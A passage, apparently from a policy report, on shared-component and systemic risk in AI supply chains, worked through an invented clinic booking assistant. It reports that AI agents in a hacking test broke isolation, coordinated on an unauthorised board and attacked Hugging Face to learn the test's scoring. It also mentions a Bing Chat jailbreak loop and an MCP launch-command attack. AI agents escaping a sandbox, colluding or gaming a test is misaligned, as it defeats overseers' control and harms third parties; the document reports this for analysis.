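Shared components also have benefits that an estimate of β leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues point out that sharing spreads the cost of building a component well, and an improvement to it helps everyone who uses it. If supplier R changes the records connector so that it reports "history unavailable", all 200 clinics can get the fix within days. If each clinic had commissioned its own connector, the integrator would have to find and correct the same fault up to 200 times, and some clinics would probably never hear about it.

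The integrator installs updates at five clinics first because a faulty update would otherwise reach every clinic as quickly as a repair does. With that precaution, it could reasonably keep one records connector and one gateway, and spend its money on making the components that are meant to check each other less alike. It could move model B to another host, write separate instructions for it, and try a small open-weight model in its place. A new paired test would then show whether there were fewer joint misses.

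## Assessing the risk to a whole sector

If 200 clinics share a booking assistant, one faulty component can leave all of them without it on the same morning. A clinic that assesses only its own service will miss this risk, because sharing the system doesn't change how often its own assistant fails.

Suppose each of 200 clinics loses its assistant on 1 per cent of days. (All figures for the clinics are invented.) If each clinic ran its own independent system, an average of two clinics would be down per day. Six or more would be down on about one day in 60, and 20 or more on fewer than one day in ten trillion. If all the clinics shared one system, the average would still be two, but all 200 would be down on one day in 100 and none on the other 99.

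When each of n clinics loses the assistant with probability p, the average number down is np. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between outages at any two clinics. The standard deviation is about 1.4 clinics if outages are independent, 6.4 if ρ is 0.1, and 19.9 if the clinics always fail together. The average stays at two throughout, because ρ doesn't appear in np.

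All the clinics can go down at once even if only part of each clinic's downtime has a shared cause. Under the beta-factor model, if that part is a tenth, all 200 clinics are down together on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years. The integrator could easily run the assistant for two years without seeing such a day.

The number of clinics that fail at once matters because help is limited. Suppose a regional team of ten receptionists can stand in at ten clinics. With independent systems, the team would almost always be large enough. With one shared system, 190 clinics would have no cover on 1 per cent of days. Sharing therefore raises the average number of clinics without cover from almost zero to 1.9 a day, even though the average number of outages stays the same.

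### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that many firms fail together. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term through several definitions. Kaufman and Scott, whom economists often cite, use it to mean the breakdown of an entire system rather than its individual parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz put more weight on chains of losses, in which one institution's failure brings down the next. Bank runs spread this way in the 1930s. An outage at a shared supplier hits every customer directly, without such a chain.

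The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as risk from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, when the effects could reach the whole EU market and spread through the products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Hacker and colleagues object that this definition looks at one model's abilities, whereas decades of research on finance have focused on the connections between institutions. The threshold could miss a modest model embedded in critical infrastructure and include an enormous one that hardly anybody relies on. However, regulators can apply it before anyone has built a product on the model. The EU's Digital Services Act instead applies its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A count of users is closer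 to the financial meaning, but it is only available once people already depend on the service. An assessor of the booking assistant could know that model A exceeds the AI Act's threshold and still not know how many clinics could lose their service together.

Hacker and colleagues derive four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: how much of the system the harm affects, whether it exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether it is reversible, and how unpredictably it could spread. Patients can telephone if the assistant fails at one clinic, but if it fails at 200, many of them may go to hospital emergency departments, where a man with a heart attack then waits longer. He has never used the assistant, so no clinic would include him in its own count of harm.

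They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create such risks. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example among clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One widely used model or platform fails | Every clinic's assistant misreads the same way of describing pain |
| Several models | Models fail in the same way because of similar data or design | A rival assistant built on other models misreads it too |
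| Model and platform | AI inside a large platform creates a feedback loop | The platform trains its next model on old bookings, including urgent requests filed as routine |
| Model and institution | AI becomes part of how an institution decides | A health authority funds doctors according to the number of requests marked urgent, so clinics whose patients play down their symptoms get fewer |

The levels help an assessor go beyond the first row, where most people would look. They don't provide a probability for any row.

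### How insurers divide the problem

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate these probabilities. A company that insures all 200 clinics could pay for two outages a day from its premiums, but 200 claims on one day might ruin it. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues divide its sources into single points of failure, correlated losses and systemic risk from interacting agents. The last column of the table adapts their research proposals to each category.

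| Source | Examples | What an estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | An outage at one of the three cloud companies that supply about 60 per cent of the computing behind AI agents | The share of products that use each supplier, how often and how long it fails, and how many customers have a working backup |
| Correlated losses | A court ruling that widens liability; a jailbreak that works on every model | The chance of the trigger, the share of products exposed to it, and the time until a fix |
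| Interacting agents | Agents from different companies that react to one another until a small error grows | A map of which agents exchange messages, the volume of traffic, and tests with many agents at once |

Single points of failure are the easiest to estimate, because cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years. Some involve no fault. If a provider retires a popular model, the risk of every product built on it changes on the same day. Correlated losses may affect products that have no supplier in common, in which case a dependency map won't reveal the exposure. In the 1980s, for example, a change in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse.

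Interacting agents are the hardest case. Trout and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which users coaxed into playing an evil character in 2023. The users posted the results online, and the chatbot retrieved those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. Nobody had designed this feedback loop. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

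A usable estimate needs a precise definition of the event, the routes by which losses spread, and the size of a rare loss, such as one with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in a year. For the clinics, a similar figure is the number down on the worst day in a hundred, which is about six if their systems are independent and 200 if they share one system.

For now, insurers mostly limit cover to tens of millions of dollars and exclude large outages at model providers. The booking assistant's integrator should therefore check whether its policy covers such an outage, the event most likely to affect all its customers. The report's optimism that the industry can offer much higher limits by 2030 calls for some caution, because Trout's employer maintains an AI standard for insurers to use and would gain from a larger market.

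### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a hub where developers download AI models and datasets. If the integrator replaced model B with a small open-weight model from the hub, the clinics would also depend on Hugging Face, probably without knowing it.

Attackers broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them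 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The incident combines two of the insurers' categories. Hugging Face is a potential single point of failure for everyone who downloads from it, and the attack came from agents interacting in a way their developer had not intended.

To work out how many of the hub's users the attack affected, an assessor needs to know which files the attackers could read or alter, which access keys they could have copied, and who downloaded what while they were inside. Only the hub has most of that information, and the number of attackers is no substitute for it. Users had no public warning until three days after the attack ended, so until then, developers whose product fetched a fresh copy of its model at every restart would have had no reason to change that.

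Users can check whether a model file has been altered without the hub's help. If the integrator recorded its model's hash before 11 July and the file still gives the same hash, nobody has altered it. A company that first downloaded the model on 12 July has no earlier hash to compare and needs one from the model's developer. Both companies should replace any access keys they kept on the hub, since a matching hash doesn't show that the keys are safe.

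By 31 July the European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent hacking incidents, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At about the same time, EU financial supervisors said in a statement that they had begun asking some important technology suppliers how they assess and reduce risks from frontier AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The supervisors can question suppliers directly because finance already has rules for companies that many firms depend on.

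### How financial regulators assess shared suppliers

Financial firms in the UK must first plan for the failure of their own services. A bank identifies its important business services, such as card payments, and sets an impact tolerance for each, the greatest disruption it considers tolerable. It then maps everything each service depends on and has to show that the service could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

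A bank could do all of this well and still not know that its competitors rely on the same cloud host and the same emergency plan. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities pooled those registers to identify the suppliers that matter to the whole sector (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They weighed how important each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how readily customers could replace the supplier (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

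Whether customers can substitute another product depends on how much time they have. The booking assistant's integrator could replace its gateway library with direct calls to each model, but this would take two weeks of work, so the gateway has no substitute during a three-day outage.

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their systemic services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

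| Regime | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Nine: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle from July 2026; BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 from November 2026 |
| EU, under DORA | 19 since November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom |

The UK names come from the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* and, for the second group, from The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Neither regime has designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but UK oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic. The government's announcement doesn't list those services.

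An AI developer may soon join the EU list. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that on 2 December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future. It also reports that an official at Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later". In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate particular AI firms, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The Treasury intends to keep the number of designations small, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

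Regulators had a reasonable case for starting with cloud hosts. A host may hold all of a bank's data and run most of its software, while a bank can sometimes replace an AI model within hours. Overseeing hosts also covers many of the outages that would stop a model, but it does much less to protect banks from a model that keeps running after its developer has made it worse.

Financial firms already depend considerably on outside AI. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Across all kinds of technology, third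 parties caused a third of the failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### Systems that keep running but get worse

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that rules built around outages miss a typical way AI fails. His example is a model that scores loan applications. The lender takes on a new group of customers, whose finances look different from those in the training data. The model still scores every application on time, and all the availability monitors stay green, but its decisions become less and less accurate. If the lender defines its impact tolerance as a number of hours without service, the lender never records a breach.

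Engineers who run large computer networks call it a grey failure when a component neither works properly nor stops. Shelby thinks this is the normal case with AI. A developer's update can have the same effect as new customers, and it affects everyone who uses the model. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. People noticed because the change showed in almost every conversation. A slight drop in accuracy on unusual loan applications could go unnoticed for much longer.

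Shelby also blames the way firms divide the work. One team checks whether a model is accurate and fair, another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a list of what the firm depends on. The first team may approve a model without considering what the bank would do if it became unavailable, and the second team's plans may cover losing the model but not getting bad answers from it.

His paper doesn't count such failures, so it can't show how common they are. The gap may also lie less in the rules than in how firms apply them. Shelby says an impact tolerance can limit the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a bank could already set a maximum number of wrong decisions. The FCA has since moved in this direction. According to Legal 500, in October 2026 it told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, and confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents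 will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. But a firm can report a silent failure only after someone has detected it, so it still needs a way to measure whether its AI systems' answers are right.

### A stress scenario for the clinics

Neither financial regime covers clinics, but a health authority or the integrator could use the same method. The assessor chooses a severe but plausible event, assumes it hits every clinic, and works out when the service exceeds its tolerance. In this example, each clinic receives 1,000 requests in a ten-hour day, and 1 in 20 is urgent. The service exceeds its tolerance if an urgent request goes unrecognised for more than two hours.

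**Loss of the models for three days.** Cloud host H fails, and neither model answers. The integrator's software correctly sends every request to the receptionists. Each clinic has one receptionist free to read them, at one a minute. Requests arrive at 100 an hour and she reads 60, so 40 more pile up every hour. A patient who writes t hours after the outage began has 40t requests ahead of her and waits

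40t ÷ 60 hours

The wait reaches two hours when t is 3, so the clinics exceed their tolerance three hours into a three-day outage. A plan that starts on the second day would be far too late.

By the end of the third day, each clinic has 1,200 unread requests, of which about 60 are urgent, or 12,000 urgent requests across the 200 clinics. Once the models are working again, they can sort the backlog quickly, but each clinic then needs same-day appointments for those 60 patients as well as for the day's usual 50 urgent patients.

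Any single clinic could keep up with one extra receptionist. The regional team has ten, enough for ten clinics. The other 190 need a plan that requires neither a model nor more staff, such as adding to the form a short list of danger signs and an instruction to telephone at once if any apply. The assessor would then have to check whether the telephone lines could handle calls from patients of all 190 clinics on the same morning.

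**Silent degradation for three weeks.** An update to the messaging connector starts cutting the ends off long messages, so both models miss the same symptoms. The assistant stays up and every patient gets a prompt reply, but the share of urgent requests that both models miss rises from 11 to 50 in 10,000. The clinics receive 10,000 urgent requests a day, so over 15 working days they misfile 750 instead of 165.

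Each clinic handles 15,000 requests in those three weeks and misfiles about four urgent ones, instead of the usual one or so. Few clinics would see a pattern in that. Suppose a clinician at each clinic rereads 20 routine requests a day, which takes about 20 minutes. One clinic's sample would include a misfiled urgent request about once in 190 working days. If the integrator pools the samples, it can check 4,000 requests a day and should find about five misfiled ones a week, compared with one in a normal week.

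The tolerance for this kind of failure has to be set as a number of errors. If the integrator investigates whenever the pooled sample contains four or more errors in a week, it will raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of normal weeks. It will have about a 77 per cent chance of catching the degraded assistant in the first week, and about 95 per cent by the end of the second. These figures assume that the clinicians recognise every misfiled request, which they can do only if they read the original message rather than the shortened one.

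The integrator also has to decide in advance how it will respond to the alarm. If it switches the assistant off everywhere, it causes the same outage as in the other scenario, and within three hours urgent patients at all 200 clinics are waiting too long. Restoring the previous version of the connector would be much safer, if the integrator has kept a copy and rehearsed the change.

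## Dividing responsibility between provider, integrator, deployer and tool supplier

To restore an older version of the messaging connector, somebody must have kept a copy and somebody must have the authority to install it at 200 clinics. Somebody must also compensate patients who were harmed because their urgent requests went astray in the meantime. If the organisations in the deployment chain haven't agreed on these responsibilities before the fault appears, each can reasonably expect another to act.

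### Four principles that disagree

A duty can go to whoever controls the cause of the harm, whoever knows about the danger, whoever can fix it most cheaply, or whoever profits from the product. When a kettle catches fire, these are usually all the manufacturer, but in an AI deployment chain they are often different organisations.

One example, with invented sums, is the blank history that the records connector returns after a timeout. The 200 clinics pay the integrator a total of €80,000 a month. The integrator pays €3,000 to provider A, €2,000 to supplier R and nothing for the gateway library.

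Supplier R controls the cause, since it decided what the connector returns when slow. Provider A may be the only company that knows how model A treats a blank history. Supplier R could probably fix the fault with the least effort, and that afternoon's work would help all its customers. The integrator earns by far the most from the product.

Each principle also has its own weakness. Several organisations may control the same cause, as here, where the integrator could have made its own software check for blank histories. A duty that depends on knowledge gives a company a reason not to look for failures. If provider A must warn only about failures it knows of, provider A is safer if it never tests blank fields. The party that can fix a fault most cheaply is often hard to identify until someone has traced the fault, and may turn out to be an unpaid volunteer. The company that profits most may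 be unable to repair the cause, although it can usually pay someone who can.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It argues that the law becomes incoherent if it blames one member of the chain for an outcome that several produced. That seems right, but the criteria still need an order of priority for when they conflict.

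One option is to assign the duties of preventing, detecting, reporting and paying for a failure separately, because different principles suit them. Prevention should generally go to an organisation that controls the cause and can change it cheaply. Detection requires someone who can see what happened to the patient. The company that sold the product can pay first, then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

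### How far each organisation can see

*How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (Cobbe and Singh, 2023) describes AI products as passing through "many hands". The systems involved belong to different organisations, and a company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but may know little about anyone further along the chain. Cobbe, Singh and Michael Veale call the limit of what one organisation can see along the chain its accountability horizon.

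For the booking assistant, provider A can see no further than the integrator, and the clinics can't see as far as the gateway library. The integrator learned about host H only in its second round of questions.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that uses the product. Suppliers may keep the knowledge to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' parts interact, so it appears only in use.

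A duty to disclose helps mainly with the first of these. Supplier R can't disclose a danger it hasn't noticed, and nobody can disclose an interaction that nobody has tested. The integrator therefore needs the right to question suppliers and the duty to test the assembled product.

### What EU law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for both the developer of a general-purpose model and a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The booking assistant's integrator is therefore also a provider under the Act, but of a system rather than a model.

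Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use rules, how it works with outside software, the format and maximum length of its inputs, and where its training data came from. The documentation must also give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. But the annex doesn't require an error rate on any task or the conditions under which a test result holds. A developer could complete every item without explaining what its model does with a blank history.

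The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 goes a little further. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its transparency chapter publish contact details for integrators and answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. The booking assistant's integrator could use this route to ask provider A about blank histories, though the provider may reply that it has never measured their effect.

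Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that the EU classifies as having systemic risk. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce EU-level risks; secure the models; and report serious incidents to the authorities, mainly the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 gives integrators no right to read these reports.

An integrator that fine-tunes a model may take on the developer's duties. In February 2025, A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* described the amount of fine-tuning this would take as uncertain. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the integrator becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

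Suppose model A has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The limit is then 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of patients' messages would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is more than a million times below the limit. Hardly any integrator will cross it. The rule is easy to apply, but computing is a poor measure of how much a change matters for safety. The medical fine-tuning in the Japanese tests lowered the models' safety scores, and fine-tuning on a similar scale would leave the original developer as the model's provider. The integrator would still have to answer for the finished system.

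### When the product is high-risk

The Act's heavier duties on integrators and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. The booking assistant could be high-risk for two reasons. Managing a clinic's appointment queue might count as emergency healthcare patient triage, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. The assistant would also be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

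The integrator is the assistant's provider from the start. Article 25 concerns organisations that take over or change somebody else's system. A chain of clinics that put its own logo on a high-risk assistant would become its provider, although the companies may divide the work differently by contract. A clinic would also become the provider if it substantially modified such an assistant, or if it set up a general office chatbot to sort patients by urgency.

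In that last case, the clinic becomes the provider and the chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, then requires the maker to give the clinic sufficient technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the terms of service can leave a small clinic to meet all of a provider's duties without this help.

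A different paragraph of *Article 25* covers the integrator's own suppliers. Its current text requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to this list. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that negotiators wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to general-purpose model developers and make breaches punishable. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

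This should strengthen the integrator's position, but both sides have a duty to make the agreement. If provider A offers only its standard terms and refuses to add anything about failure modes, the integrator could arguably be in breach as well. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts about tools, services and components, but the paragraph that allows this doesn't mention contracts for AI models, for which a small buyer probably needs such terms most.

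Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, so the gateway's volunteers owe the integrator nothing under this rule. The exemption does not cover open-source general-purpose models. If the integrator replaced model B with an open-weight model, the Act would apparently require a written agreement with a developer that may not know who has downloaded its model. Such agreements seem impractical for a model with thousands of users.

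*The factory gate fallacy*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, summarises deployers' duties under Article 26 as oversight by competent people, monitoring, relevant input data and log-keeping. The input data duty covers only data the deployer controls. A clinic controls what its staff enter in a patient's record, but not whether the connector delivers it. The integrator therefore has to deal with the blank history in its own design and can't pass it to the clinics as a data quality problem.

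The Omnibus also postponed these rules.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 25 and 26, for uses in Annex III | Integrators, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
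| The same articles, for regulated products such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for its type is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so an integrator could have a legal reason to postpone a useful redesign. Making the system report "history unavailable" seems too small a change to count, but replacing model A with a different model might count. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of any design change.

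Supervision is divided in a similar way. The AI Office generally supervises a system if one company made both the system and the model inside it, with exceptions that include medical devices. Since the booking assistant's integrator rents its models, a national authority would supervise the assistant while the Commission supervised the models' developers. If an urgent request were misdirected because of how the assistant and the models interact, neither authority would be supervising the whole product.

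### Who pays an injured patient

The AI Act gives a patient no general right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does if a defective product causes an injury. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a remote server. Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

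If the clinics are in the EU, the patient could claim against the integrator as the manufacturer of the assistant. She could also claim against provider A or supplier R if a defect in its component made the assistant defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can demand the full amount from any of them, and they must then settle their shares among themselves. A clause in the integrator's contract with provider A that limits liability does not affect her claim.

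She may still find the defect hard to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. But the basic test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court might well find that a product that returns a blank history with no warning fails that test. It is much less clear whether a model fails it by missing 1 urgent request in 100 because some messages are vague, since a receptionist would miss some of them too.

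The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. If a fault in the volunteers' gateway library injures someone, the integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the whole product. The AI Act's exemption has a similar effect, so an integrator that installs the free gateway takes on a risk that it can't pass back to the library's developers.

### American state laws for large developers

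California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers.

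California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A booking assistant that delays one cancer referral a month at different clinics would never reach that threshold. The law also doesn't apply to an integrator that rents a model and sells a product built on it.

An integrator can still use the published reports, which must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. But unlike the EU rules that will apply to high-risk systems, California's law doesn't require the developer to sign an agreement with the integrator or answer its questions. Duties between American companies therefore depend mostly on their contracts, sector rules and each state's ordinary negligence and product liability law.

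### What the API contracts leave with the integrator

Most integrators accept a model provider's standard terms. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms and usage policies as of late 2025. Both companies revise their terms, so an assessor needs the version that the integrator accepted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Building products for others | Allowed | Allowed |
| Medical uses | No tailored medical advice without suitable involvement of a licensed professional | A qualified professional reviews healthcare output before it reaches consumers |
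| Limit on liability | The customer's payments over 12 months | The customer's payments over 12 months |
| Provider's indemnity | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | Claims that authorised use or output infringes intellectual property |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days for changes that matter to the customer | Generally 30 days |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. Under the indemnities in the table, both companies would help an integrator whose product reproduced a copyrighted text, but not one whose product missed a cancer. That integrator could still sue provider A, but it would have to prove a breach of contract, and provider A's liability would be limited to €36,000 if the integrator paid €3,000 a month. If a patient won €600,000 for delayed treatment, the integrator could recover at most 6 per cent of that from provider A.

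A&O Shearman asks companies whether their contracts deal with the "squeezed middle". The integrator is in that position here because it can't negotiate with provider A, and a group of 200 clinics may well insist that the integrator accept unlimited liability for injuries. Its remaining options are to insure itself, raise its prices or build a product that depends less on model A being right.

The row on medical uses probably matters most to the clinics, and they may never have seen it. Telling a patient that she can wait three weeks could easily count as a healthcare decision under either policy. The integrator would then have promised its model provider that a qualified professional reviews such decisions. But clinic staff no longer read every routine request, and the clinics never signed the provider's terms. The integrator has to either require the review in its own contract with the clinics,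 with a named role responsible for it and enough paid time to do it, or not use the model.

Notice of new terms doesn't cover a change to a classifier or an update to a model that keeps the same name. The integrator should ask for a contract clause that requires advance notice of both, and for the right to stay on the tested version for a fixed period.

### The dispute over MCP's local servers

MCP allows a connector to run on the same computer as the AI application. The application starts the connector by running an operating-system command, and the two programs then exchange text through standard input and output (STDIO). In April 2026 OX Security, which later surveyed MCP registries, called this design a systemic flaw.

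The problem arises when outsiders can influence the command. Suppose the integrator's software had a settings page where a clinic could add its own connector by entering a launch command. An attacker who reached that page could enter a command that copied every patient's file. The computer would run the command without checking whether it started a connector.

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that OX found the same kind of weakness in LangFlow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Cursor, Windsurf and other products, and that the findings led to at least 14 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

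Anthropic confirmed the behaviour but called it expected and declined to change the protocol. In its view, developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking what goes into the command. According to ai-blogpost.vercel.app, Anthropic argued that filtering the commands would either break this way of connecting or move the weakness down a layer. The security company ARMO took a similar position. It advised teams to take the same care when starting a local server as when installing any other software package, because both run other people's code.

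OX wanted the protections built in once, so that every product would inherit them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists OX's four proposals. MCP's software kits would start only servers described in a fixed manifest and would block high-risk programs by default. A developer who wanted to build commands from changing input would have to turn on a setting marked as dangerous. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

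Anthropic's argument has merit, because the feature exists to start a program, and the supplier of a general software kit can't know which programs a particular product needs. A list of permitted programs also offers less protection than it seems to. Many connectors start through Python or a package launcher, and an attacker can use these to run almost anything if the list allows them.

But OX has the stronger argument about defaults. When the developers of at least five products make the same mistake, telling each of them to be careful is not enough, and a change to the shared kits would reach developers who had never heard of the problem. The dangerous-mode setting looks like the strongest proposal. It would not affect products with fixed commands, and it would make the other developers stop and think. It would also break some existing products until someone updated them, but that would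 probably do less harm than a series of break-ins. OX has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the entries in the catalogue don't depend on its opinion.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because both sides can prevent the harm. The kit's maintainers can do it for everyone with little effort, and each integrator can do it more precisely for its own product. The booking assistant needs only three connectors, so its integrator can write any launch commands into the software and offer no setting for changing them. This takes about an hour and removes the danger from the settings page even if the protocol never changes.

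### Who should assess the risk to everyone

The four principles work badly when many products together cause the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess and reduce the risks of their own uses of AI, but not systemic risks. It criticises arrangements where each company examines only the part it makes or uses, because these can reduce many separate hazards without reducing the combined harm.

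The essay compares this with the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when a levee broke. The authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. An engineer who looked only at the levee would have missed much of what needed repair.

It therefore recommends that policymakers start by mapping the people, organisations and technology behind a particular harm. It also recommends that companies bring in outside experts, because firms lack independence and their routines can filter out unwelcome information. Some risks come from interactions between products that no single developer or deployer can see.

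*The factory gate fallacy* argues that every organisation that adopts AI should have people directly responsible for the AI's safety. The fallacy in the title is the belief that safety work ends where the product is made. The paper's best example is American guidance for banks from 2011, which makes a bank responsible for the risks of a financial model even if a vendor built it. Under the guidance, people who understand the model but didn't build it must challenge it. A small bank may scale this work down but can't skip it.

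The essay also cites figures suggesting that adoption has outpaced oversight. In banking, 70 per cent of firms use AI agents in some way, but fewer than 12 per cent describe their governance as well defined and properly resourced. It cites a survey of more than 670 professionals in which about half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. A clinic could easily do the same and appoint a record-keeper who has never seen how the assistant sorts a request.

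The two essays disagree less than their recommendations suggest. A clinic can't carry out the assessment of its own use that the Knight Institute's essay calls for unless somebody there understands how the assistant fails. But more safety staff at each clinic wouldn't reveal that 200 clinics depend on host H, because the contracts that show this belong to other companies. *The factory gate fallacy* similarly concedes that only a model provider can see patterns of attack across all its customers.

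The comparisons with older industries support the case for each firm being competent to manage its own systems more strongly than the case for each firm assessing systemic risk. Banks have to manage their own models, but financial regulators identify the suppliers that many banks share. The author acknowledges using Claude to extend the argument from cybersecurity to eight other industries, so the comparisons should be checked by people who work in those industries.

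The clinics' small size is also a practical obstacle. The essay puts security staffing at about 1 to 1.5 full-time posts per 100 employees. At that rate, a clinic with 12 employees could support less than one day of security work a week, while all 200 clinics, with 2,400 employees, could support 24 to 36 full-time posts. Even a shared team of five could review the assistant properly and notice when many clinics had the same problem. Each clinic would still need one person who knew how to stop using the assistant and whom to call.

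### Who does what for the booking assistant

The table lists the booking assistant's duties under the current contracts. The arrangement is invented, and "pays" refers to the party that bears the cost first, before trying to recover any of it from the others.

| Cause of the hazard | Prevents | Detects | Reports | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records connector returns a blank history | Supplier R | Integrator | Integrator, to supplier R and the clinics | Integrator |
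| The messaging connector cuts off a long message | Nobody | Nobody | Integrator, to supplier M | Integrator |
| Provider B changes model B without notice | Nobody | Nobody | Reseller, if provider B tells it | Integrator |
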